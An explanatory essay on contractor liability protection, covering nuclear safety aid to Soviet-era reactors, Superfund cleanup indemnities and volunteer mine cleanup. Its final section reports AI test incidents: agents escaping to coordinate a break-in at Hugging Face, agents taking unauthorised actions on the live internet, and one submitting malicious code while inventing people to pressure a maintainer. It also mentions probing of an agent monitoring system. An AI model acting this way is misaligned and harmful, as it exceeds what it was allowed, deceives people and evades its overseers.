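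Suppose that the aid cuts the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%, and that an accident would do $10 billion of damage. Without aid, the United States expects to lose $1 million. With aid, and a 10% chance that a court would make it pay for all the damage, it expects to lose $10.5 million. The aid prevents $100 million of expected harm, but a government that counted only its own losses would not give it.

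The example probably overstates the risk to the government, which also has sovereign immunity. Private contractors do not have that immunity, so the problem is more serious for them.

### Where repairs went ahead

In 1994, Foratom identified one significant exception, the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, where the Swiss-Swedish company ABB was repairing two reactors of a modified Chernobyl design. Of the countries with the highest-risk reactors, only Lithuania had joined the Vienna Convention, and it also had a national liability law.

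Lithuania had also signed the Joint Protocol, which links the Vienna Convention to western Europe's Paris Convention. Before the protocol took effect in 1992, neither convention covered damage that crossed from one group of countries into the other. This mattered for a company like ABB because radiation from Ignalina could reach Sweden, where ABB had assets. Sweden had joined the protocol by 2003, but Switzerland had not, so the protection was incomplete.

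The experience of other countries suggests that the law mattered, although the protection took different forms.

| Country | Protection for suppliers in early 1994 | Western hardware work |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | National law, Vienna Convention and Joint Protocol | ABB's repairs at Ignalina |
| Czech Republic | Vienna Convention, with a national law in preparation | Westinghouse's contract for the Temelin plant |
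| Bulgaria | A regulation guaranteeing protection, attached to each contract | Wiring repairs, spare parts and fire trucks |
| Russia and Ukraine | Agreements with the US government, with national laws in preparation | Largely stalled |

The US Export-Import Bank would not issue its binding loan guarantee for Temelin until the Czech parliament had agreed to join the Vienna Convention. Parliament voted unanimously to do so in February 1994, and the bank's board approved the guarantee the next month. According to GAO, Westinghouse had a second safeguard because it could withhold the nuclear fuel, without which there could be no reactor accident, until the country passed a law to put the convention into effect.

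Bulgaria took a simpler approach. It had not joined a liability convention or finished its own law, but every contract included a copy of its regulation, so each firm could see its protection in a document it had signed. This is close to what the American firms lacked in Russia.

The comparison covers only a few countries, and the link between Lithuania's law and ABB's decision is an inference. Ignalina produced nearly 60% of Lithuania's electricity, which gave the government a strong reason to accept a foreign firm's terms. The Czech utility was buying equipment for new reactors of a safer design, so Westinghouse faced less danger there than it would have at an old Russian plant.

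Later experience in Ukraine also suggests that joining a convention is not enough to satisfy foreign companies. Ukraine ratified the Vienna Convention, but Western companies still insisted on a separate letter of indemnity before working there. A convention depends on local courts and officials to apply it, and foreign firms may not have trusted Ukraine's.

### How the hardware work resumed

The Energy Department restarted the American work by moving overall management from Brookhaven to another of its laboratories, Pacific Northwest, and taking direct charge of the projects that supplied emergency batteries and fire safety equipment. Brookhaven kept some lower-risk work, including a Russian training centre.

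Equipment deliveries then began. In November 1995 the contractor Burns and Roe shipped batteries for the Kola plant in northern Russia to replace Russian ones that were a safety hazard. The batteries keep safety systems running in a power cut. By GAO's October 1996 review, workers had installed them at one of the two reactors, and much of the fire safety equipment for the Zaporizhzhya plant in Ukraine had arrived.

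It is less clear what the private firms got in return. Brubaker and Spector report that major contractors in Russia, including many of the national laboratories, demanded indemnities from the US government. The government gave them to several laboratories but did not offer them to purely private companies, many of which declined to take part in some programmes. Burns and Roe and Bechtel, which supplied fire safety equipment to the Smolensk plant, went ahead anyway. Perhaps they judged the risk from batteries and fire doors acceptable once a government department was managing the work, though this is a guess.

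If so, the department had worked around the problem without solving it. The 1993 agreements were still between governments, and a firm that fitted a cooling valve still had no promise it could enforce.

### How much of the delay came from liability

The 1996 review looked closely at 13 of the programme's 196 safety projects and found that 11 were late. Liability had held up four of them, all of which involved installing safety equipment in plants. Six had trouble with customs.

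For three of the four projects, GAO recorded the original completion date, a revised date and an estimate of the delay caused by liability.

| Project | Original date | Revised date | Months late | Months lost to liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kola batteries | July 1995 | September 1996 | 14 | About 12 |
| Smolensk fire safety | December 1994 | November 1996 | 23 | 8 |
| Zaporizhzhya fire safety | December 1994 | December 1996 | 24 | About 12 |

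The three projects were 61 months late in total, and liability accounts for about 32 of those months. Liability also delayed a battery project at the Kursk plant by about a year. These figures include the time taken by the change of management, and they come from officials and contractors who may have preferred to blame a legal problem rather than their own planning.

The rest of the delay had several causes. In October 1994 customs officers impounded 100 fire suits and other equipment on their way to Smolensk because nobody had paid import duty, although the equipment was supposed to enter duty-free. A court declared it abandoned and gave it to a city fire department about 100 miles away. The firefighters noticed the power plant's name on the back of the suits and eventually sent them on, almost a year after they reached Russia.

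Some delays had more than one cause. Russia's nuclear utility insisted on testing American fire safety equipment and wanted the United States to pay. Brookhaven agreed, but the liability dispute held up the money. Pacific Northwest then offered about $60,000, and the utility and the testing laboratory could not agree on how to share it. Bechtel's staff could not visit the plant for more than two years. Without the liability dispute, the tests might have started before the argument over money did.

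Work that carried little liability also ran late. In 1992 an American official told Congress that a Russian plant at Novovoronezh would have 35 new emergency procedures in use by mid-1993. By March 1996 the plant had approval for only 22. The documents had been ready since 1992, but the Russian bodies that had to approve them were slow.

Spending figures suggest that liability was not the main reason the money was spent slowly. The NRC, the American reactor regulator, trained its foreign counterparts and did not repair reactors, so liability should hardly have affected it. Yet by March 1996 it had spent only 39% of the money it had received, while the Energy Department, which did the repairs, had spent 43%. In Russia, the NRC had spent 32% and the Energy Department 37%.

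European aid had other problems. Officials from the recipient countries told GAO that the European Union's procedures were cumbersome, and some suspected that its programmes served Western contractors more than reactor safety. Senior officials at the International Atomic Energy Agency said that the reactors' faults were already well documented and that the plants needed hardware, not more studies. EU officials replied that they needed the studies to set priorities.

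Donors and recipients also disagreed about how dangerous the reactors were. Russian officials called closing the country's Chernobyl-type reactors "pure fantasy" and did not accept that the oldest designs posed serious inherent risks. A plant manager who thinks the reactor is safe has little reason to hurry a foreign repair through the approval process.

Liability delayed the American hardware projects by about eight months to a year, but it probably explains little of the slow pace of the programme as a whole. It may also help explain why so much of the aid went on studies, though donors would have needed many of those studies anyway. The evidence that liability affected the $1 billion in European loans is mainly Foratom's own claim. The 7% completion figure is almost no evidence of liability's effect, since it dates from less than two years after the programme began, and by 1996 only one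 of GAO's 13 projects was finished.

Donors had contributed about $1.9 billion to the programme by April 2000, according to GAO. Experts who met in 1999 agreed that the plants had become safer, with the most progress in Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia and the least in Russia. Hungary and the Czech Republic had joined the Vienna Convention by 1994 and Russia had not, but the experts thought that each country's economy also affected its progress. Only one of the highest-risk reactors had closed since the programme began, at Chernobyl in 1996.

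### Russia's case against paying for everything

Russia had once accepted almost everything the Americans wanted, in a June 1992 agreement on Cooperative Threat Reduction, a US programme to destroy and secure Soviet weapons. Russia promised not to bring claims against the United States or its contractors, except in contract disputes, and agreed that third parties' claims over their work would be "the responsibility of the Russian Federation". The agreement had no exception for reckless or deliberate harm, and it did not reserve Russia's sovereign immunity.

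Even this did not fully reassure contractors. Defense Department officials and American firms tried to give Russian contractors the jobs most likely to cause a disaster, such as dismantling nuclear submarines and building rail cars for nuclear weapons. If there was an accident, victims would then mostly sue Russian organisations.

From 1993 on, Russia usually insisted on exceptions. It would not pay when an individual had caused harm on purpose, and it kept its immunity. Brubaker and Spector give several reasons for its resistance.

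One problem was that Russia could not always check the technology it received. It often had the right to approve equipment before using it, but Western firms sometimes supplied technology so complex that even the firms did not know its faults. The software the United States gave Russia in 1995 to keep track of nuclear materials turned out to have a flaw. A foreign employee outside Russian supervision might also cause damage deliberately.

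Another reason was that Russia did not share the donors' view of the danger. Donors argued that Russia was already liable for its own reactors and that their aid made accidents less likely, so Russia would be better off even if it kept all the remaining risk. That argument holds only if the aid does reduce the risk, and Russian officials who thought their plants were safe could see a foreign crew as a new hazard. Similarly, the Russian designers of the Temelin plant feared they would be blamed for an accident after Westinghouse changed their design.

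Politics may also have played a part. Some Russian officials seem to have seen the weapons programmes as an attempt to disarm their country while the United States built missile defences. Brubaker and Spector think the financial risk may have mattered just as much.

A lawyer who drafted the 1992 agreement explained that American negotiators refused exceptions because terms such as "reckless" were hard to apply to inherently dangerous work, and because the US government had only limited authority to take on huge liabilities. The United States was also paying for the work and controlled little of it.

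Both positions were reasonable, but the American terms were harsher than those Western governments gave their own plant operators, because Russia had to accept unlimited liability with nobody to share the largest losses. The exception Russia won for deliberate harm is close to the one in the international conventions.

The dispute held up other programmes for years, including a multibillion-dollar plan to dispose of 34 tons of Russian weapons plutonium. American participation in a joint project with Norway and Russia to reduce Arctic military pollution lapsed in September 2002, partly because the three countries had not agreed on liability.

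### A letter for every contract

In 1995 Russia promised the European Commission that it would indemnify contractors working on EU nuclear safety projects, but European firms doubted that a promise between public bodies would be enforceable as a contract under Russian law. They refused to hand over safety assessments and recommendations they had already written for Russian plants, because they feared being held liable if a plant followed their advice and then had an accident.

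The Commission offered a "comfort letter" promising to use legal and diplomatic means to make Russia keep its word. This was much like what the American contractor had asked for in 1994, but the European firms kept withholding their reports. They wanted Russia's atomic energy ministry, Minatom, to confirm for each contract that Russia's promise also applied under civil law. Minatom apparently began issuing such letters, which eased the problem.

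A letter of this kind names the firm and the contract, so the firm no longer has to rely on a government to enforce the promise for it. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which managed a G7 fund for urgent repairs, attached a model letter to its 1995 agreement with Russia. The model letter covered subcontractors and suppliers as well as the main contractor.

The approach also shaped a larger programme to clean up nuclear waste and spent fuel from Russia's northern fleet. Twelve countries spent years negotiating it. Talks broke down in June 2001 over liability and taxes, and much of the argument was about the American phrase "hold harmless". The countries reached agreement in Norway in January 2003, but the following month the United States proposed liability terms like those of 1992, which every other participant rejected. By April the countries had agreed that the United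 States would work under the 1992 agreement and the others would put their liability terms in a separate protocol. Brubaker and Spector expected the protocol to follow the earlier European agreements, with their letters of indemnity.

The letters got reports released and contracts signed, but many suppliers still limited themselves to low-risk work. Russian officials disliked the letters, and one complained that foreign partners ignored Russia's progress on its own liability law. The letters also would not protect suppliers if Russia were unable to pay.

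### Could Russia have paid?

Brubaker and Spector imagine an explosion on a submarine that Russia is dismantling with American help. Radiation spreads downwind, and victims sue everyone involved for $500 million. If a court makes the American contractor pay, Russia has to reimburse it. But the United States was expected to give Russia about $400 million a year under the threat-reduction programme. Russia needed that aid and could not easily find $500 million itself, so the United States would in effect be paying its own contractor.

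One estimate put the damage from a repeat of Chernobyl as high as $100 billion. Russian insurers had formed a pool for nuclear accidents, but they intended it to cover only about $80 million. The Soviet Union had paid nothing to victims outside its borders after the original accident. An American court might also refuse to enforce the indemnity if it thought Russia had agreed only because it was in a weak position.

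Russia's limited means were a problem for contractors and a bigger one for victims, whom the agreements hardly considered. None of the agreements required Russia to buy insurance or set money aside.

The same donors had asked for more from North Korea. In 1995 an international consortium led by the United States agreed to supply it with two reactors. North Korea had to make its operator solely liable and arrange insurance or other security before any fuel arrived. But the two sides never settled the details, and General Electric asked the US government for an indemnity. When members of Congress objected and the government did not provide one, the company withdrew and the consortium had to find another supplier.

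Brubaker and Spector propose that Russia cover the first $400 million of damage through insurance and public money. Donors would share losses above that, much as American reactor owners do under the Price-Anderson Act. With 20 to 30 countries in the pool, each would pay an average of $3.3 million to $5 million for every $100 million of claims. Donors could also help pay Russia's insurance premiums as part of their aid.

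They also suggest bonds whose buyers would lose their money after a nuclear disaster. For each $1 billion of bonds, every percentage point of interest above the normal government rate would cost donors $10 million a year. That would be cheap if investors wanted only two or three extra points, but nobody knew how many they would want. The bonds would have covered ageing reactors and weapons plants in a country where investors had little reliable data, and insurers charge most for that kind of uncertainty.

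## Do contractors really refuse? Evidence from cleaning up hazardous sites

Some of the firms that refused to repair Soviet-designed reactors may have been bargaining, since a company that wants free protection from liability has reason to say it can't work without it. We can't check this in the reactor programme, because no government offered the same firms the same jobs on different terms. American hazardous-waste cleanup comes closer to a test. The government gave cleanup contractors free protection for several years and then withdrew most of it, and some of the same firms worked throughout for clients that offered none.

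### Why Congress protected cleanup contractors

In October 1988, two firms working for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) deliberately blew up an unstable cylinder of hydrogen cyanide at a waste site in Nitro, West Virginia. Some 3,000 nearby residents had to leave temporarily. The explosion went as planned, but GAO cited it in *Superfund Contractors Are Being Too Liberally Indemnified by the Government* (1989) as an example of the liabilities cleanup contractors could face.

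The Superfund law can hold a contractor that moves waste strictly liable. One trucking company had to pay for an entire cleanup after its truck, carrying waste from a site, tipped over at a highway interchange. According to the Department of Defense's *Report to Congress on the Indemnification of Contractors Performing Environmental Restoration* (1993), it was the only cleanup contractor that a court had ordered to pay such costs.

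Until the mid-1980s, contractors relied on insurance and on a promise in their EPA contracts to cover anything above the first $1 million. Then most insurers stopped selling pollution cover because they feared courts were reading the new environmental laws too broadly. Later payouts partly justified that fear. The Department of Defense cites a RAND survey of four national insurers, whose average payments on hazardous-waste claims rose from $9 million in 1986 to over $17 million in 1989. About 88% of what they had spent by 1992 went on legal costs, which left little for cleanups or victims.

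Contractors also doubted EPA's promise. No statute specifically authorised it, no fund existed to pay claims, and federal agencies may not normally commit money that Congress has not approved. In 1986 Congress answered these complaints with section 119 of the Superfund law, which gave contractors two protections.

Under the negligence standard, a cleanup contractor is liable under federal law for a release of hazardous material only if the contractor was careless or worse. If a digger splits a buried drum that no reasonable survey would have found, the firm has no federal liability. If the crew carelessly skipped the survey, EPA may reimburse the firm's damages and legal fees under the indemnity, unless the firm was grossly negligent or acted deliberately.

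Neither protection covers strict liability under state law. In a state whose courts treat waste cleanup as unusually dangerous, a careful firm could owe damages and get nothing from EPA, even though EPA could pay negligence claims against a careless firm.

Congress required each contractor to look for insurance before receiving an indemnity, and it required each indemnity agreement to have a deductible and an upper limit. EPA set a deductible of $100,000 but no limit, and it wrote the indemnity into its standard contracts without checking whether firms had looked for insurance. Any payments would come from the Superfund, which had about $1.3 billion uncommitted in March 1989.

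### What the same firms did for other clients

Congress told GAO to study whether contractors needed indemnity. By June 1989 there were 1,082 indemnity agreements, about 970 of them with firms on EPA-managed cleanups, and nobody had made a claim under any of them. The lack of claims is weak evidence about the danger, because most of the cleanup work had not begun. Of roughly 1,200 sites on or proposed for the national priority list of the worst sites, EPA had finished cleaning up 41 and started on another 204. Pollution injuries can also take years to appear.

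GAO confirmed that insurance was scarce. It found three sellers, compared with one in its 1987 review.

| Seller | Whom it would cover | Most it would pay | Highest premium quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | Cleanup contractors, usually for one site | $5 million | Not given |
| Reliance | Construction subcontractors at a single site | $2 million | $300,000 |
| Demeter | Engineering firms only | $1 million | $300,000 |

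Premiums could reach a third of the policy limit. A $300,000 premium for $1 million of cover is fair only if the chance of a full payout is 30%, and the claims record contained no evidence of a risk that high. Insurers charge heavily when they can't estimate a risk, as the surveys of actuaries found, and few of them were competing to bring the price down.

Contractors told GAO that they would refuse or be reluctant to do Superfund work without indemnity. GAO also asked 14 of EPA's 44 main contractors, which together held 38 contracts worth $4.7 billion, whether they did similar work for the companies that had caused the pollution. Six did at least some of it without indemnity. Four did it only with indemnity from the polluter, and four refused to work for polluters at all.

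The sample was small, and firms were included because they had attended meetings between GAO and their trade associations or because the associations had suggested them. Eight of the 14 firms behaved roughly as a firm that needed protection would, and the other six did not.

State contracts provided a larger comparison. EPA's regional offices counted 58 firms that held 98 state contracts for Superfund work without the federal indemnity. Fifteen of these firms, which held 40 of the contracts, were getting the indemnity on their work for EPA.

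EPA also surveyed all 50 states in 1988, and 43 reported no difficulty hiring cleanup contractors. Firms were generally willing to work without an indemnity from the state, but less willing to indemnify the state. Five of the 13 states that could require contractors to indemnify them had some difficulty finding qualified firms, compared with two of the 29 that neither gave nor demanded an indemnity.

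The contractors replied that they worked without indemnity only when a job carried very little risk. GAO had not assessed the risk of each job, though it pointed out that all the sites were on the priority list and so posed serious dangers. But this doesn't fully answer the contractors, because taking soil samples at a dangerous site may be fairly safe. In a 1988 survey by an engineers' association, firms also said they sometimes worked without liability protection because a site was remote. The same firm might therefore accept a rural site in Montana and refuse one beside a housing estate, where the cleanup matters more.

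### Making protection cost something

Contractors got the indemnity for free, so EPA could not tell from their requests whether they needed it. GAO recommended making the indemnity part of the competition for contracts.

Suppose one firm bids $10 million and asks for an indemnity, and another bids $10.3 million and asks for none. If EPA estimates that the indemnity will cost it $500,000, it would treat the first bid as $10.5 million, and the second firm would win. A firm would then ask for protection only if it valued the protection at more than EPA's estimated cost. GAO also suggested a simpler method, in which EPA would first offer a contract with little or no indemnity and raise the amount only if no qualified firm bid.

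New Jersey already adjusted bids in this way. By February 1989 it had awarded 30 engineering and design contracts with indemnity and two construction contracts without it. The design firms kept asking for indemnity even though it counted against their bids, which suggests that they valued the protection or that the state had priced it too low.

EPA agreed that a test could be useful but doubted it was practical. With no history of claims, it could not easily price an indemnity. Many of its contracts covered several sites not yet chosen, so nobody knew what the work would be. The law also required it to choose engineering firms, which were about half of its main contractors, on their qualifications before discussing price. GAO answered that EPA already had insurers' premiums as a guide, and that a rough price was better than treating the indemnity as free.

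EPA paid the Planning Research Corporation nearly $1 million to help draft its indemnity policy. During this work, the company won two indemnified Superfund contracts with a potential value of over $300 million. GAO did not accuse the company of bias, but criticised EPA for giving too little attention to the apparent conflict of interest.

GAO also wanted EPA to negotiate limits on its existing indemnities immediately. GAO's online record of the recommendations, *Superfund* (1989), shows that EPA declined because it would have had to reopen its agreements and write an interim policy. The open-ended indemnities stayed in place for more than three years.

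### What happened when the indemnity ended

In October 1989 EPA proposed adjusting bids, much as GAO had suggested, and almost every comment it received was negative. Most commenters wanted the government to cover claims of up to $200 million or $250 million, but none gave a factual basis for those amounts. EPA's *Superfund Response Action Contractor Indemnification* (1993) reports that all sides acknowledged the programme had never had a claim near that size.

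EPA dropped the adjustment as unworkable and chose GAO's simpler method. Starting in January 1993, EPA would offer new contracts without indemnity. If too few qualified firms bid because there was no indemnity, EPA could advertise the job again with one. That indemnity would normally have a $50 million limit and expire after ten years. Firms with existing indemnities had to accept new limits or lose their contracts.

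The Department of Defense collected the early results, along with those of two other clients.

| Client | Indemnity | Response from contractors |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, January to October 1993 | None on new contracts | Enough competition for all 20 contracts |
| New Jersey, after its indemnity law expired in 1990 | None | 5 bids for one design job and 16 for another |
| Defense Department | Rarely offered | Ten or more responses to most of 78 tenders |

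EPA's 20 contracts were worth about $3.8 billion, nearly all of it for design work. New Jersey passed a new indemnity law in 1992 but had not needed to use it.

Bechtel and EBASCO, two of the largest engineering companies, had told Congress that working for the Defense Department without indemnity meant being asked to "bet the company". A construction association reported in 1992 that EBASCO had refused to sign a Navy cleanup contract because the contract's protection was so limited. But both companies won Navy environmental contracts with no indemnity in 1993, Bechtel in April and EBASCO two months later.

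The threat to walk away probably failed because each firm had competitors. If ten companies all refuse to bid, the client has to offer better terms, but if one of them bids, it wins the contract and the other nine gain nothing by refusing. A threat to refuse is more believable when only one or two companies in the world can do the job.

Other conditions made it easier for firms to accept work without indemnity. Contractors on Superfund sites lost the indemnity but kept the federal negligence standard. Most Defense Department sites were not on the priority list, so firms cleaning them up generally had neither protection. They bid anyway, though those sites tended to be less contaminated. Insurance was also becoming easier to buy. According to a lawyer's paper in the appendices to the Department of Defense report, recession and military cuts had hit defence contractors hard, and many saw cleanup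 as a growing market.

The number of bidders also doesn't show which firms are bidding. New Jersey noticed that some firms had stopped bidding and blamed this at least partly on the lack of indemnity. Only 17 of the 100 largest environmental contractors on a trade magazine's list appeared in the Defense Department's records, which were incomplete. Of the 50 cleanup contractors whose net worth the Navy supplied, 22 were worth less than $1 million and only two were worth more than $100 million. The theory of judgment-proof firms predicts such a large share of small firms. But construction has many small firms anyway, and the Navy had no figures from an earlier period with indemnity to compare these with.

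The hardest work was also still to come. The Defense Department had completed 289 projects to design or carry out cleanups and expected 4,280 more cleanup actions. As with the reactors, firms might have been warier of cleanups than of studies.

The contractors' main claim was that the government would soon run out of qualified firms, but the early record shows that it did not. There is less evidence on whether the government lost some of the best firms or paid more for the rest. State officials had not noticed higher prices, but nobody had compared bids for the same job with and without indemnity.

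### Volunteers at abandoned mines

Abandoned mines are a different problem because the people who want to clean them up may not be paid. Miners in the American West dug for gold, silver and other metals for more than a century, and until 1980 they could usually abandon a mine when it stopped making money. More than 100,000 abandoned sites now have health or environmental hazards, and cleaning them up could cost $50 billion or more, according to EPA's *Doing More Together*. Many leak acid and metals into streams. State agencies, charities and fishing groups have offered to help, but two federal laws could make them responsible for the pollution they were trying to reduce.

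Anderson (2025), in *Could Good Samaritans Fix America's Abandoned Hardrock Mine Problem?*, explains that a group treating water at an abandoned mine risks being classed as the mine's operator under the Superfund law. If nobody can find the company that caused the damage, the group may have to pay for all the pollution at the site, including what was there before it arrived.

The Clean Water Act requires a permit for anyone who discharges pollution into a stream through a distinct channel, such as a pipe or ditch. Courts have ruled that the drains and diversion channels used to manage runoff at old mines can count as such channels. Suppose a volunteer group routes mine water through a settling pond that removes half of its zinc. The stream is cleaner, but the group may now be discharging the remaining zinc without a permit. It could face penalties, and private citizens can sue to enforce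 the law.

In 1999, legislators first introduced a bill to protect such volunteers. It failed, and so did many later versions, even after a spill from the Gold King Mine in Colorado turned the Animas River orange in 2015. EPA offered volunteers letters of reassurance, but these gave little protection.

Congress passed the Good Samaritan Remediation of Abandoned Hardrock Mines Act in December 2024. President Biden and Democratic leaders backed it despite opposition from some environmentalists (Northey 2024, *Biden signs good Samaritan abandoned mine cleanup bill*). The Act allows EPA to issue up to 15 permits over seven years. A permit holder has no Superfund or Clean Water Act liability for the work its permit covers.

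The conditions are strict. Applicants must have had no part in causing the pollution and must show they have the skill and money to finish the job. The project must be low-risk and must not involve opening or plugging a mine entrance, the sort of work that led to the Gold King spill. The National Law Review lists other exclusions, including sites on the Superfund priority list, sites with a responsible owner and sites where mining continued after 11 December 1980.

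The Act's protection is also limited. If the work leaves the site "measurably worse" than before, the volunteer must take reasonable steps to restore it or risk losing the protection. The Act does not block ordinary tort claims, so a farmer downstream could still sue if moving a waste pile made the irrigation water more acidic.

### The first permit

EPA issued the first permit in September 2026 to Trout Unlimited, a river conservation group, for the Bodie Mine in Okanogan County, Washington. The plan was to dig as much as 790 tons of contaminated mine waste out of the bank of Toroda Creek, remove polluted sediment from 400 feet of streambed, and rebuild the bank with rock and native plants. Trout Unlimited started as soon as it had the permit. The fieldwork was complete by October, according to EPA's web page *Good Samaritan Remediation of Abandoned Hardrock Mines Program*.

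EPA estimates that the work will keep about 104 tons of waste a year out of the creek. At that rate, the 790 tons would have taken seven or eight years to wash away. The permit came 21 months after the Act was signed, and the digging took a few weeks.

The project shows that the new process can work and that this liability shield, despite its gaps, was enough for one volunteer. It doesn't show how many others the old rules had kept away. Trout Unlimited had helped lead the bill through Congress, so it had a reason to go first and make the law look good. EPA also intended to start with well-studied sites where success was nearly certain. It will take years to find out whether the creek stays cleaner and whether anybody sues.

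The number of applicants will be better evidence. EPA held ten meetings with potential applicants in 2025 and hopes to have all 15 projects under way by summer 2028, if enough groups come forward. If many more than 15 apply, liability was probably holding volunteers back, but if few do, money may be the larger obstacle. The Act set up a fund for cleanups but put no money in it, and Anderson considers funding the greatest barrier to large-scale work.

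### Why a volunteer's refusal is easier to believe

A contractor that fears a lawsuit can raise its fee. A volunteer has no fee.

Suppose a group with $10 million in assets raises $400,000 to move mine waste away from a stream, and thinks there is a 5% chance that a court will make it pay for a cleanup costing more than it owns. Its expected loss is $500,000, more than the project costs. A contractor facing the same risk could add $500,000 to its price, but the group would have to ask its donors for $900,000 to do $400,000 worth of work. It could instead plant trees along another river with almost no legal risk.

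The group also has less reason to bluff, since it isn't holding out for a better price. It might still exaggerate its fears to get a more favorable law, as contractors did.

The paid firms and the volunteers also faced different kinds of liability. The firms worried mainly about an accident during the cleanup, which good work makes less likely. A volunteer at a mine could be liable for pollution that was already there, even if every step went perfectly, so being careful gave it little protection.

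In theory, this makes the volunteers' fears more credible, but the evidence on paid firms is much better. EPA could count the bids it received with and without indemnity, but nobody counted the volunteers who considered cleaning up a mine and decided against it after talking to a lawyer.

### Shields, careless work and insurance

One objection to protecting contractors from liability is that it excuses poor work. The Superfund indemnity was open to this objection because it covered negligence above a $100,000 deductible, a small sum on a contract worth hundreds of millions. By late 1993 EPA had paid or was paying on five claims, two of them under indemnities older than section 119. The total was under $385,000, mostly legal fees. These claims don't suggest widespread carelessness, but few cleanups had finished and injuries could still appear.

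Removing the indemnity hurts victims if the careless firm cannot pay damages. Fourteen states had gone further and given contractors immunity, so an injured person could not sue the firm and might have nobody else to claim from. Immunity attracts bidders at no cost to the state because the victims bear the loss.

Critics of the Good Samaritan approach argue that it undercuts the Clean Water Act, because permit holders need only make measurable progress rather than meet the usual pollution limits. Anderson warns that EPA might judge progress generously, since it is hard to measure at a mine with other sources of pollution nearby. But the Good Samaritan law excludes polluters and any site with a responsible owner, which weakens the argument. At the remaining sites, the usual alternative is no cleanup. A volunteer must also provide financial assurance, money that EPA can draw on if the work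 goes wrong.

The other objection is that government protection delays the growth of a private insurance market. A firm with free, unlimited indemnity has no reason to buy a policy, and GAO thought EPA could have created demand by requiring firms to look for one. EPA hoped that ending the indemnity would help the market grow.

The insurance market recovered. By 1993 EPA had approved about 50 policies for its contractors. One offered $10 million of cover for about 2.25% of the contract price. On a $20 million contract that is $450,000, or 4.5% of the policy limit. In 1989 cover had cost as much as a third of the limit. But insurers had begun returning before EPA changed its rules, so the indemnity had not kept them out entirely. EPA had also started telling contractors in early 1989 to look for insurance, which may have helped.

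The new policies still left out the claims contractors feared most. Many covered only claims made while the policy was running, and the better ones extended that period by up to ten years. But illnesses caused by a botched cleanup may take 10 to 30 years to appear. For a three-year job that began in 1993, even a ten-year extension would have run out in 2006. A neighbour who fell ill in 2015 would still have had a claim against the contractor, but the policy would not have covered it.

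## What AI evaluators and security firms are exposed to now

Cleanup contractors in the late 1980s struggled to buy insurance and could not tell how courts would treat them. Firms that test AI systems for dangers have much the same problems today, but they lack the indemnity that Congress gave those contractors.

### Who tests AI systems from outside

Developers test their own models, but they also let outsiders do some of the testing. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is among the best known of these outsiders. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that the AI company Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). That summer METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's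 offices investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of a government department, tests models with some of the developers' safety filters switched off. Security firms try to break into systems or misuse them, usually for a fee. University researchers and hobbyists probe public models without anyone hiring them. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of outside assessment, most evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the access that ordinary users get.

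Hosts such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and the volunteers who maintain open-source software, also do safety work when they remove malicious files. They may have no contract with the company whose agent caused the trouble.

Evaluators' pay is mostly undisclosed because they tend to work under confidential contracts drafted for each job. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Demand for their work is likely to grow, since the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent evaluators and an Illinois measure, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

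An evaluator can face claims from people harmed during a test, from people harmed later by a system it judged safe, and from companies whose terms it violated or whose computers it misused.

### Harm during a test

The Hugging Face break-in began as a test of AI agents' hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the escaped agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unapproved message board. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI ran the test itself, so no outside evaluator was at risk.

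AISI was the evaluator in a second incident two weeks later. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

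Suppose a private firm had been running the test for a $200,000 fee, the maintainer had accepted the code, and 5,000 companies had each spent $20,000 removing it. Their losses would total $100 million, 500 times the firm's fee. Many American courts reject negligence claims by strangers for purely financial losses, so the firm might owe much less. It would face a greater risk of liability if the code had shut down hospital equipment and injured a patient.

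The claimants would also have to prove that the firm was careless, and AISI's account contains evidence for both sides. Open internet access and disabled filters have been common practice in such tests, and courts usually treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, though not as proof. But AISI had accepted the risk of open access for earlier models and was slow to reconsider as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task appear impossible unless the agent went beyond its limits.

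Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. An evaluator that gives such agents open internet access in 2027 can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen trouble.

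AISI is now adding tighter network controls and live monitoring. If courts come to expect the same of everyone, small firms will have to pay for it. The developer might share the cost of an accident, since it built the model and allowed the evaluator to switch off the filters, but its share could depend on their contract.

### The legal response to the Hugging Face break-in

By early August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena later that month, according to the office's press release, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California sued on 16 November.

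Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares. California wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices, the return of any money OpenAI improperly obtained, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation of the competition law.

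The total penalty depends on how a judge counts violations. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The penalties would come to $400,000 if the judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, or $5 billion if the judge instead counted a million misled customers.

California's complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). This allegation concerns how a company ran a safety test, so a state might try a similar argument against an outside evaluator. The claim that OpenAI misled the public depends more on OpenAI's own promises.

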